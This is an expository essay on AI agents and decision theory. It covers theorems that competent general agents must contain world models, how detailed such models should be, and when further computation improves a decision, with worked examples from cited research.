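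Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to succeed at long and varied tasks must learn a world model. This removes one reason for following Brooks, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning a model. It doesn't show that he was wrong about agents that can check the world before they commit to an action. In the button test, the agent must step left or right before it has ever pressed the button. If it could press the button twenty times first, it could start with no knowledge of the button and still choose well.

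That also separates the theorem from universal intelligence, which counts an agent's learning in environments it has never met. A fast learner in a new environment would fail Richens and colleagues' test at first, because they compare it with the best policy for that environment. Their theorem is about what an agent must know once it is competent. They suggest that animals may have faced similar demands when a first mistake could kill them, and that this might explain how abilities such as planning and imagination evolved. This is speculation, but it fits the kind of goal the proof requires.

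Moving between environments can require still more knowledge. In 2024 Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Suppose a warning light and an alarm always come on together. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing whether one triggers the other, until somebody removes the light and the agent has to predict whether the alarm will still sound.

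### Agents with only immediate goals

An agent that cares only about what happens next doesn't need this kind of model. In the game with two coins, the player who always guesses "one head" needs to know that one head is the most likely result, but doesn't need to know whether its probability is 50 or 90 per cent.

Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an agent always chooses the best action and has to achieve each goal immediately after its first action, its choices put no limit on any individual probability in the environment. This is because its actions could all have exactly the same effects. Every choice would then be equally good, whether the probability of reaching the goal was 1 per cent or 99, so we couldn't infer the probability from its choices.

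The agent's choices still contain some information. If its goal is to reach the river in one step and it takes the left-hand path, we know that path is at least as likely to lead there as any other. But this only ranks the actions. The deeper goals in the proof reveal the size of a probability because they compare it with a fixed number of successes.

### An experimental test

To test their procedure, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in a given state could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each number of steps. They then used a simpler version of the procedure to estimate the probabilities from the agents' choices.

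With goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.066 for those trained on 10,000. With goals of depth 100, the errors were 0.156 and 0.032. Goals deeper than 100 made almost no difference, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. In 10,000 random steps, each combination of state and action comes up about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

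Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of the agents. The procedure still worked, and the average error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem would predict. This is encouraging, because real agents often do well on most tasks and very badly on a few.

However, the agents in the experiment had explicit world models. They estimated the probabilities from experience, then used the estimates to decide what to do. The experiment shows that we can recover a model from an agent's choices when we know the model is there. A stronger test would be to train agents without explicit models and see whether the procedure recovered equally good estimates.

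### Random choices, hidden states and memory

Richens and colleagues' proof covers only agents that can see everything relevant about their situation and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

If we allow random choices, we have to require a δ below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between two options will pick the better one half the time, so it will always succeed at least half as often as the best agent, even if it knows nothing about the button. If δ is below one half, the agent has to favour the better option whenever the difference between the two is large enough, and we can recover the probability from which option it favours. The guarantee is weaker than before, with a largest error of about 0.12 instead of 0.075 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a goal depth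 of 101.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals would be enough. In Richens and colleagues' proof, the goal of having the door open exactly three times in ten presses includes 120 separate sequences, one for each possible order. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as "the door opens on one press, or it stays shut on two presses in a row". If a perfect agent prefers the first sequence, P must be at least (1 − P)², so P is at least 0.38. We can narrow P down by varying the lengths of the two runs, and the error falls faster with goal depth than in the original theorem.

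Cifuentes proves that the same guarantee holds when states are hidden, even if the agent cannot tell any of them apart. After its first step, the agent can move at random, because there is no time limit and random movement will eventually bring it back to the button as often as necessary. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out. It only needs to know the probability that determines its first step.

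The result holds because the goals refer to the real states, which the agent can't see. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the hidden probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also undermine the result. The result is therefore a rather weak answer to what an agent with limited senses must know.

Nayebi tests what an agent knows by setting it bets about future observations. For example, the agent might have to bet on whether it will see a red door if it walks down a corridor. An agent that usually bets correctly must be able to tell likely observations from unlikely ones, but its bets needn't show how likely they are, since it should bet "yes" whether the probability is 60 per cent or 90. Nayebi proves that even perfect bets of this kind can leave two different environments indistinguishable. This can be solved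 by letting the agent choose between betting on the red door and entering a lottery with known odds. If it prefers the red door to a 70 per cent lottery but not to an 80 per cent one, its estimate is probably between the two.

Memory matters because situations that look the same can call for different bets. Suppose that two corridors look identical from the entrance, but the agent passed a different sign on the way to each. The chance of a red door is 90 per cent in one corridor and 10 per cent in the other. An agent that forgets the sign has to treat both corridors the same way, so if it visits them equally often it will win half its bets however it chooses, while an agent that remembers the sign can win 90 per cent. The forgetful agent's average regret is therefore about 0.44. Nayebi generalises this into a lower limit on the regret of any agent whose memory does not distinguish between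 situations that call for different confident bets.

The theorem on memory and Nayebi's other main results use average regret, so a few complete failures don't invalidate them. Nayebi shows that an agent that can see everything and has low average regret on a suitable set of goals must still have a world model that is accurate on average, even if the agent chooses at random. But unlike in the original theorem, the largest possible average error never falls below the average regret, no matter how deep the goals become.

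The recovered model predicts what will happen if the agent takes a certain action. But however successful the agent is, the model can't in general determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, two medicines might each cure half of the patients who take them. An agent could know both figures exactly and still have no idea whether a patient who wasn't cured by one medicine would have been cured by the other.

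### How much one goal requires

Most of these theorems concern agents that can pursue many goals. Harwood and colleagues ask how much an agent must know to achieve one goal perfectly. They give the agent a reward function, which assigns a fixed reward to each state, and calculate how much we learn about the environment by finding out which policy is best.

Suppose there are two states and two actions. A policy specifies one action for each state, so there are four possible policies. Harwood and colleagues start from complete ignorance, treating all environments as equally likely, and prove that each policy is best in exactly a quarter of them. This holds because the names of the actions are arbitrary. For any environment in which one policy is best, we can swap the effects of the actions to get another environment in which a different policy is best. Learning which of the four policies is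 best therefore rules out three quarters of the environments, which is 2 bits of information.

For n states and m actions (n is now the number of states, not the goal depth), there are mⁿ policies, and the best one carries n log₂ m bits. This holds for any reward function that doesn't give every state the same reward, whether the agent maximizes its total reward over a limited time, its average reward or a total that gives later rewards less weight.

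Richens and colleagues' experiment used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The best policy for one reward in such an environment carries about 46 bits of information, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 independent probabilities. Recording each probability to the nearest hundredth would take more than 12,000 bits, so the policy contains less than half a per cent of the information in even a rough world model. The 46-bit figure depends on having no prior reason to expect one action to work better than another, but a different starting point would be unlikely to remove so large a difference.

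This partly reconciles Brooks with Richens and colleagues. A specialist can behave perfectly while containing very little information about its world, and the robots that best support Brooks's claim are specialists. An agent needs something like a full model only when it must achieve many goals, including deep ones.

### Having a model and using it

These theorems show that an agent's policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues say this explicitly, and they don't claim that the agent knows anything in a deeper philosophical sense.

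Block's table of stored replies suggests an extreme case of this gap: a table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. It would satisfy the theorem perfectly, and we could recover the probability of the door opening from its entries, just as we could from the choices of an agent that calculated it. The table would contain an excellent world model, in the sense used so far, without ever predicting anything.

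To find out whether an agent uses such information, we have to examine how it makes its choices. Jenner and colleagues did this by altering a chess network's internal values. Examining an agent's internals can also reveal knowledge that doesn't affect its behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might have learned a good world model but plan with it so badly that their procedure could not recover the model.

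Virgo and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether a model belongs to the agent at all. They count an agent as a good regulator if there is some starting point from which it and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states for ever. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, and the room is always below 22 degrees when the heating is on. An observer can say that the thermostat, while heating, believes the room is below 22 degrees. These beliefs also change sensibly, in that a new belief never rules out anything that the previous belief and the latest sensor reading allow.

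The observer has to choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and how to interpret the agent as pursuing that goal. Virgo and colleagues therefore hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, although the agent does have the patterns that make the interpretation possible. Sometimes the interpretation is possible but pointless, as with a doorstop, which is a good regulator but has only one state, so the belief we attribute to it never changes. A detective's beliefs change with every clue, and in this case the model that the theorem supplies should match what the detective actually knows.

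This is a good objection to inferring a substantial world model from success at a single task. It is less effective against Richens and colleagues, because we can't give a doorstop a series of different goals and watch it change its behaviour. Observers who agree on how to describe the states, actions and goals will all get the same numbers from the same agent, and they can compare those numbers with the environment.

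Observers have to know that the agent is competent, though. The procedure produces numbers for any policy, even one that always steps left. From that policy, we would conclude that the door never opens. If an agent acts consistently on mistaken beliefs, the procedure recovers those beliefs. Richens and colleagues treat this as a useful variation, since it would let us find out what an agent believes without assuming that its beliefs are true.

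Legg and Hutter, who hold the effectiveness view, claim that understanding is already implicit in their definition of intelligence, and the theorems partly support this. Success at many deep goals does seem to require at least the predictive part of understanding. But their measure, universal intelligence, is a weighted total over many environments, so an agent could score highly while knowing little about some of them.

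The theorems also give the process view some support, since they prove that an agent's behaviour can limit what might be going on inside it. Nayebi shows that if two agents bet almost perfectly on the same tests, and their memories make no unnecessary distinctions, they must distinguish between the same situations, even if they store them in different forms. But the agents needn't follow the same steps, and the proofs don't require them to use the repeated trial and revision that Richardson and colleagues consider essential to intelligence.

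Joseph Chen's definition, which requires an agent to benefit from accurate predictions, falls between the two views. If an agent succeeded at enough deep goals, we could recover accurate predictions from its policy. Chen could still refuse to call it intelligent, but he would have to show that its success didn't come from using those predictions.

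## How detailed a world model should be

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that succeeds at many deep goals must contain a world model, but this doesn't mean the model should be as detailed as possible. The usual reason to leave out detail is that it takes time and memory. Detail can also lead to worse decisions, even when time and memory are unlimited.

### Small errors over many steps

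Suppose two models each forecast a 100-step process, and their errors at each step are independent. If the first predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, its chance of getting all 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the second is right 99.9 per cent of the time, its chance is about 90 per cent. Testing the models only on single steps would show a difference of less than one percentage point.

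Adding detail makes long forecasts less reliable because the model has more to get wrong. If each step includes ten details, and the model gets each detail right 99.9 per cent of the time, it gets the whole step right about 99 per cent of the time. It then gets all 100 steps of a forecast right only about 37 per cent of the time.

A forecast can contain mistakes and still lead to the right choice. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on the error in predicted reward when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If each simulated step goes wrong with a probability of at most 0.001, and the model scores the final result correctly, the expected reward it predicts after 100 steps is off by at most 0.1. The agent will therefore choose the best option if that option's expected reward is more than 0.2 above the next best. With a probability of 0.01 per step,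 the limit rises to 1, which is the largest error possible with these rewards, so it no longer guarantees the right choice.

Agents can avoid much of the problem by looking at the world again after each action. *HaM-World* (2026) tests an agent that plans a few steps ahead, acts, then plans again from what it observes. On four control tasks, the best planning horizon (the number of steps the agent looks ahead) was between 6 and 14. Raising the horizon from the system's usual 6 to 20 made results on three of the tasks 8.8 to 85.8 per cent worse, and planning took three to five times as long. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) varies the horizon, shortening it in situations where the model's errors build up quickly.

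The model that predicts single steps best may not be the best for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a task of reaching distant targets, and the version with the most accurate one-step predictions did worst. That version may have made the planner commit to extreme actions. But the versions also differed in how much context they used, and three versions are too few to show which explanation is right. In this comparison, better prediction did not bring the benefit that Joseph Chen's definition of intelligence also requires.

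### Looking less far ahead

Errors also limit how far ahead an agent should look when it learns its model from experience. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied this with 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. They judged every policy with a discount factor of 0.99, so rewards about 100 rounds away still mattered. But they let the agent plan with a lower factor, which gave later rewards less weight.

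The agent learned its model from 5 to 50 short runs of ten random actions each. It then worked out the best policy for that model, and Jiang and colleagues tested the policy in the real problem. The best factor for planning rose as the agent got more data, but its average stayed below 0.65, which corresponds to looking less than three rounds ahead. Planning with the true factor of 0.99 gave worse results, even though the agent had all the computing time it needed.

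Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the data along with the real ones. Five runs give the agent 50 observations to cover 20 combinations of state and action. If an action happened to lead somewhere good both times the agent tried it, the model gives that result a probability of 100%. A planner that looks for the best policy in the model will tend to pick one that relies on such flukes.

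A longer horizon makes it more likely that a bad policy will look good by accident, because more policies could be the best one. If the agent cares only about its next reward and knows the reward for each action, a single policy is best wherever the actions lead (unless two actions give the same reward). As the discount factor approaches 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best, depending on where the actions lead.

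Jiang and colleagues also prove a two-part upper limit on the agent's loss. One part comes from short-sighted planning and shrinks to zero as the planning factor approaches the true one. The other comes from planning with a faulty model. Raising the factor from 0.5 to 0.9 makes this part at least 25 times as large, while collecting four times as much data halves it. The best horizon is therefore usually intermediate, and it gets longer as the agent learns more. An agent can look for it by building a model from two thirds of its data and testing the resulting policy on the other third. In the experiments, this did nearly as well as the best fixed factor for each amount of data.

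The same pattern appeared when the agent had an accurate model that was too large to search completely. In RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot collects rocks, Jiang and colleagues let a planner simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. A medium search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. A few thousand simulations spread over a deep tree give the agent very little information about any one branch.

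The random problems probably favoured short planning horizons. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, chosen at random for that problem, so the action's influence would fade within a few rounds. By contrast, in a maze whose only reward is twenty steps away, an agent that looks only three steps ahead can't take the reward into account when it chooses its first moves.

### Details that affect the choice

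A world model can leave out details that would never change what the agent does. Suppose a courier can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel, and earns $10 if traffic on the chosen route is clear and $5 if it is jammed. A detailed model predicts both the traffic and whether the parcel will get wet. Only the traffic affects the courier's pay, so the courier would choose the same route without the prediction about the parcel.

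| Result | Bridge | Tunnel | Courier earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, parcel dry | 40% | 54% | $10 |
| Clear, parcel wet | 40% | 6% | $10 |
| Jammed, parcel dry | 10% | 36% | $5 |
| Jammed, parcel wet | 10% | 4% | $5 |

On average, the bridge earns her $9 and the tunnel $8. A coarse model might contain only the chance of clear traffic, which is 80 per cent on the bridge and 60 per cent in the tunnel. It gives the same averages, so the bridge is the better choice under both models.

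Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call models like these value equivalent. Many planning methods use a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. To improve the estimate for a state, the planner calculates

expected next reward + discount factor × expected value of the next state

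Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation always gives the same answer with either model. This is stricter than requiring that both models lead to the same actions. With a model that put the bridge at $7 and the tunnel at $6, the courier would still take the bridge, but that model would not be value equivalent to the other two.

Value equivalence matters most when a model has to be small, because a small model that predicts as much as possible may use up its capacity on things that don't matter. Lee and colleagues give an extreme example in which each of two options produces a log of eleven yes-or-no entries. Only the first entry affects the reward. It is "yes" 80 per cent of the time for option A and 30 per cent for option B. Each of the other ten entries is "yes" 10 per cent of the time for A and 90 per cent for B. Suppose the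 model is so simple that it must use one probability for all eleven entries in an option's log. The values that best fit the whole log are 16 per cent for A and 85 per cent for B, so the agent always chooses B, the worse option. If we fit the same model to the first entry alone, the agent always chooses A.

On three small tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, Grimm and colleagues found that models fitted to get the values right led to better policies than models fitted to predict the next state, especially when the models were very small. They suggest that the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that learned to play chess, Go and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned.

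How much detail an agent can leave out depends on how many value functions it needs. The earlier environment with 20 states and 5 actions takes 1,900 independent probabilities to describe. Getting one value function right for every action in every state puts 100 conditions on those probabilities and leaves 1,800 free. Nineteen sufficiently different value functions leave none free. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that only a perfect model is value equivalent to the real environment for all policies and all functions. An agent with one goal can therefore use a very coarse model, but it needs a more detailed one as it takes on more goals.

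### Simple rules and scarce data

An agent may also do better by ignoring details that do matter. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that simple rules often predict more accurately than methods that use all the available information. With one such rule, called take-the-best, an agent can guess which of two cities is larger. It starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. If only one city has such a team, the agent picks that city and ignores everything else. Otherwise it moves on to the next most reliable clue.

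Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a test of take-the-best against multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue the weight that best fits the data. The test covered 20 data sets, on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had more dropouts. Regression fitted the original data more closely, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues per decision, against 7.7 for regression. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

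Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result by splitting the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

The first two parts, bias and variance, describe a method's answers across many different samples of data. Bias is the difference between the average answer and the truth, and variance is how much the answers change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part no method can predict. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, which gives it low bias but also makes it fit the chance patterns in each sample, raising its variance.

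Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting curves to London's daily temperatures in 2000, using samples of 30 days. The more complicated the curve, the better it fitted the 30 days. But a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. They also invented a place where the true curve had degree 3. There, a curve of degree 2 predicted temperatures better than a curve of degree 10, even though only the curve of degree 10 could match the true curve exactly.

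Simple rules can lose their advantage when there is more data, because more data reduces variance but not bias. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalysed one of the 20 data sets, on house prices. Take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 cases, but lost when both learned from 100. The advantage also depends on how the clues are related. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments and compared take-the-best with a version that allows for overlap between clues. The simpler version won in one environment and lost in the other.

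Parpart and colleagues also dispute that ignoring information is what helps. They prove that take-the-best and a similar rule, which counts all clues equally, are extreme cases of Bayesian inference, a method that combines earlier beliefs with new data. Counting all clues equally is like being so sure they are equally important that no evidence could change your mind. Ordinary regression is at the opposite extreme, with no earlier beliefs. They tested methods between the two extremes, and on each of the 20 data sets, an intermediate method did best.

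This is a good reason to give unreliable details less weight instead of discarding them. But the agent has to work out how much less, and if it can't, a simple rule may still be better than a detailed model that gives its data too much weight.

### What a simulation can add

Some AI agents write machine-learning programs, run them to see how they score, and keep improving the best one. Because a run can take hours, researchers have tried using a language model as a world model to predict how each program would do. Choosing between two programs based on these predictions gives the better one only about 60 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues argue that the agent needs to predict only which program would score higher, not the run itself.

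Their main theorem sets what they call a fixed-information ceiling. Suppose that, judging from the task description and the code, the first of two programs has a 70 per cent chance of winning. An agent that chooses it will be right 70 per cent of the time. Simulating both runs can't raise that figure, however detailed the simulations are, because the agent would have to make them up from the same description and code, so they would contain no new evidence about the real results. If they led the agent to choose the second program, it would be less likely to be right. The theorem stops applying if the agent gathers new evidence, for example by running a program on a small part of the data.

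Lee and colleagues tested the idea of judging programs directly by training a model, ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of programs, each labelled with the program that actually did better. On 12,438 other pairs, ForeCritic chose the better program 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent before this training and 53 to 62 per cent for general-purpose language models. Some of the programs in the test pairs had also appeared in training. On the 501 test pairs where neither program had appeared in training, ForeCritic was right 71.5 per cent of the time.

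Lee and colleagues then built ForeCritic into three existing agents, which finished their tasks 4.4 to 7.5 times as fast. Two agents' average scores changed by at most 0.01, and the third's rose from 0.527 to 0.607. A judge that was right only 56 per cent of the time lowered the scores of all three. Each average comes from one run on each of ten tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

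These experiments support learning from real runs more strongly than they count against simulation. ForeCritic had learned from the results of real programs on the same 26 tasks, and the general-purpose models had not. It would be fairer to compare ForeCritic with a world model trained on the same results. Lee and colleagues say they would have liked to compare training methods at matched scale.

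The theorem also leaves open whether simulation can make existing evidence easier to use. It compares an agent that simulates with the best possible use of the same information, which may be beyond any real agent. Most people have to work out the products, 408 and 399, to tell whether 17 × 24 is more than 19 × 21, although the question already contains everything they need. A chess position also contains all the information needed to find the best move, but Leela still plays much better when it searches.

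Lee and colleagues accept that reasoning can bring an agent closer to the ceiling, and they think experiments should settle whether reasoning or training brings it closer. In their test, letting a language model reason before answering raised its accuracy only from 52.8 to 53.1 per cent, but they limited the reasoning to 1,024 tokens.

Predicting only the winner can also leave out too much. Lee and colleagues give the example of one program that always scores 0.6 and another that scores 0.61 on 51 per cent of runs and 0 on the rest. The second wins more often, so a judge like ForeCritic should pick it, even though its average score is only about 0.31.

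### The case for more detail

The courier's coarse model works only while her pay depends on the traffic. Suppose a new customer pays $10 for a dry parcel and nothing for a wet one. With the detailed model, she can work out straight away that the bridge would earn her $5 on average and the tunnel $9. The coarse model leaves out rain, so she would have to make more trips to find out which route pays more, and until then she might keep using the wrong one.

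Detail also helps when conditions change. If the bridge introduces a $2 toll, a courier who has learned only the rule "take the bridge" will keep taking it. If she knows that the bridge earns her $9 and the tunnel $8, she can subtract the toll and switch to the tunnel. If roadworks start to jam the bridge half the time, those two figures are no longer enough, and she has to know how traffic affects her pay to work out that the bridge now earns $7.50 even without the toll.

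Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that an agent meant for many tasks should learn reusable knowledge about objects, physics and the effects of actions, instead of a separate model for every task. In Zhu's view, a model only has to capture what is relevant to its purpose, so it doesn't need to be a copy of the world. But an agent with many purposes can't always tell in advance what will be relevant.

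*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) adds that physical systems keep changing and that the most important events, such as rare failures, may never appear in the training data. A model of a pump that includes only what affects everyday decisions might leave out the faint vibration that comes before a breakdown. The paper also says a world model should help explain what is happening and why, as well as predict what comes next.

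Sometimes the agent faces a question that its model wasn't built to answer. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how a baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running at a speed that keeps the angle of his gaze to the ball constant. He can ignore the wind and the ball's speed and spin, and still end up where it comes down. But he can't use this rule to predict where the ball will land, or to work out whether it would have cleared the fence on a windier day.

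An agent can get some benefits of both kinds of model by keeping detailed records and building a coarse model from them for each new goal. The courier could note the weather on every trip, ignore it while it doesn't affect her pay, and go back to her notes when the new customer calls. This takes more memory, and it won't help if the customer cares about something she didn't write down.

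## When more thinking improves a decision

An agent with a good world model still has to decide how long to think before it acts. If the courier takes twenty minutes to work out which route will save her five minutes, she would have done better to pick one at random.

In the late 1980s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating thoughts like other actions, which take time and have expected benefits. Their paper *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* applied this to game-playing programs and gave a formula for the value of each further step of search. The idea goes back to work in the 1960s on the value of information, such as how much a company should pay for a survey before drilling for oil.

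The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from one more piece of thinking, minus its cost:

value of computation = expected value of the best option after thinking − value of the best option now − cost

Suppose that option A is worth 10 and the agent's best estimate for option B is 9. If it acts now, it takes A and gets 10. If thinking will show B to be worth either 13 or 5, with equal chance, the agent will take B in the first case and A in the second. It can then expect 11.5, the average of 13 and 10, which is 1.5 more than if it acts now. If thinking uses up 1 of that gain, the agent still comes out 0.5 ahead, so it should think first.

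Now suppose that thinking can only show B to be worth 9.5 or 8.5. The agent learns more about B but takes A in both cases, so thinking leaves it worse off by 1.

Thinking is therefore productive for a decision only if it could change the action. Being very unsure about something isn't enough. An option that might be worth 9.9 or −100 is highly uncertain, but an agent that can take A has no reason to find out which. (The thinking might still help with a later decision, as when a chess program reuses part of its search on the next move.)

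Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a robot looking for metals. It can dig at one of three sites, or stay put and receive a payoff of 1.

| Site | Chance of metal | Worth if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1 in 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Silver | 1 in 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Copper | 1 in 2 | 2 | 2 |

With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds none, it should test for copper. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, even though copper is four times as likely, because copper is worth less than the silver it has already found. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that the problem is the same if the robot is choosing calculations instead of physical tests.

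### Thoughts that are useful only together

The simplest way to use the formula is to judge each piece of thinking as if it were the last. This goes wrong when two pieces are useful only together. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, using slow and unreliable simulations. One simulation may never make her confident enough to decide against evacuating a city, but two might.

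Suppose evacuating a city costs $1 million, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado then damages costs $10 million. The manager should evacuate if the chance of damage is at least 10 per cent, and she currently puts it at 30 per cent. She has time for two simulations, at $50,000 each. A simulation gives the all-clear 90 per cent of the time if the tornado won't damage the city, and 30 per cent of the time if it will.

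One all-clear lowers the chance of damage only to 12.5 per cent, so a single simulation can't change her decision and is worth −$50,000 on its own. Two all-clears lower the chance to about 4.5 per cent, which is low enough for her to leave people where they are. The pair saves her an average of $324,000, allowing for how often both give the all-clear and for the risk that they are wrong. She would run the second simulation only if the first gave the all-clear, so the expected cost is $86,000. The first simulation is therefore worth $238,000 as the start of a sequence.

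Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, treat thinking as a sequence of decisions in this way. After each computation, the agent can run another or stop and take the option that looks best so far. The value of a computation then includes the value of everything the agent might sensibly do after it. Hay and colleagues prove that an agent using the one-step rule may stop too early but never too late, because whenever the rule calls for more thinking, the best policy does too.

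Using the one-step rule can considerably reduce a program's performance. Callaway and colleagues tested programs that predicted which of two outcomes would happen, such as whether a share price would rise or fall, after making up to 29 computations. When it was worth making more than one, a program trained to choose its computations earned between 7 and 36 per cent more than one using the one-step rule. The rule can still be much better than searching in a fixed order. Russell and Wefald called it "untenable in general", but their program for the board game Othello used it to beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

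Hay and colleagues also found a limit on how much an ideal agent should think:

average number of computations ≤ gain from knowing everything ÷ cost of one computation

In the first example, the agent would gain 1.5 from knowing B's exact value. If it had to find that value in small steps and lost 0.1 on each, it should take no more than 15 steps on average.

An ideal agent could sometimes run many more simulations. Suppose that one option succeeds half the time, and that another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes, but each simulation takes a little time. If it sees a success and then a failure, it is as uncertain as it was at the start. It can't recover the time it has spent, so if thinking was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile now. This can happen repeatedly, so even an ideal agent will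 occasionally think for longer than the decision is worth.

### The cost of deciding how long to think

Planning a sequence of thoughts also takes thought. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company that must plan its delivery routes in three cities before the trucks leave. A program can improve the routes in any city, and the company knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4, but only by dropping the first two cities and spending all six hours on the third.

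Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing time between problems in this way is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of problems grows. The division would be easy if each extra hour always brought less benefit than the one before. But programs often need time to set up before they produce any improvement, and some speed up again when they switch methods. When the agent is also unsure what its thinking will reveal, even choosing what to think about first can be NP-hard.

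An agent that tried to calculate the ideal amount of thinking for every decision might therefore spend longer on that calculation than on the decision. Calculating how long to spend on the calculation would raise the same problem again.

A more practical approach is to learn from experience which kinds of thinking tend to help. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people do this, and give the example of the match in which the chess computer Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov examined about three. Kasparov's figure can only be a rough estimate, but to come so close he must have been extremely good at choosing which positions to think about.

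Software that picks a machine-learning method for a new dataset faces the same problem, since it has to divide its time between trying new methods and rechecking the best ones so far. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, suspect that existing tools don't divide this time in a provably optimal way.

### Bounded optimality

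Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by asking which program an agent should run, instead of which thoughts it should have before each decision. An agent is bounded optimal if its program gets the best results of any program that its machine could run:

l* = the program l, among all those machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here V is the expected value of what happens when machine M runs program l in the environments E. Time passes in these environments while the program runs, so a good answer that comes too late may be worth nothing. Russell and Subramanian contrast this with a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long, so it would lose on time under tournament rules. Some program must be the best for a given computer, because its memory can hold only a finite number of programs.

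They describe, for example, a machine that reads addresses on letters and jams if the next letter arrives before it has finished with the last. In one of their examples, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the program can use three procedures. The value of running each procedure alone is the quality of its answer multiplied by the chance that the answer is ready in time.

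| Procedure | Time needed | Quality of answer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.21 |

The medium procedure gets the best results, even though the slow one gives the best answers, and no combination of the three does better. On a machine twice as fast, the slow procedure would be worth more than the medium one, 0.455 against 0.375. With a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second instead lowers the value of the answer by a fixed amount, the best program is the procedure whose answer is worth the most after that reduction.

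Bounded optimality adds a limit on thinking to the effectiveness view. Like Legg and Hutter, Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by its results and leave open whether it needs to plan or reason. But they consider only programs the agent's machine can run, which rules out AIXI and Block's table of replies. By this standard, an agent should deliberate exactly as much as the best program for its machine would.

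Bounded optimality isn't enough to measure intelligence, because each agent's program is compared only with others that could run on the same machine. A thermostat with room for a single rule may be running the best program it can, while a brilliant chess computer probably isn't. To say which of two agents is more intelligent, a supporter of the effectiveness view would do better to compare V directly, and use bounded optimality to work out how much of the difference comes from the machines.

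### Can thinking make a decision worse?

For an ideal reasoner, extra thinking takes time but doesn't lower the expected quality of the decision. After thinking, it can still do what it was going to do before. It changes its mind only when another option now looks better, so on average the change can't make the decision worse.

This depends on the agent's estimates being right on average. In the first example, thinking would show B to be worth 13 or 5, and these average 9, the estimate that the agent started with. If new estimates always average out to the old one in this way, then

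average of the best estimate after thinking ≥ best estimate before thinking

When more thinking can't change the choice, the expected result is the same with or without it. As the agent thinks more, its expected result rises towards what it would get if it knew everything.

More thinking can still make a particular decision turn out worse. There is a 2.7 per cent chance that both of the manager's simulations give the all-clear and the tornado then hits the city, costing $10 million that she would have avoided by evacuating at once. She was still right to run them, because on average they save more money than these errors cost.

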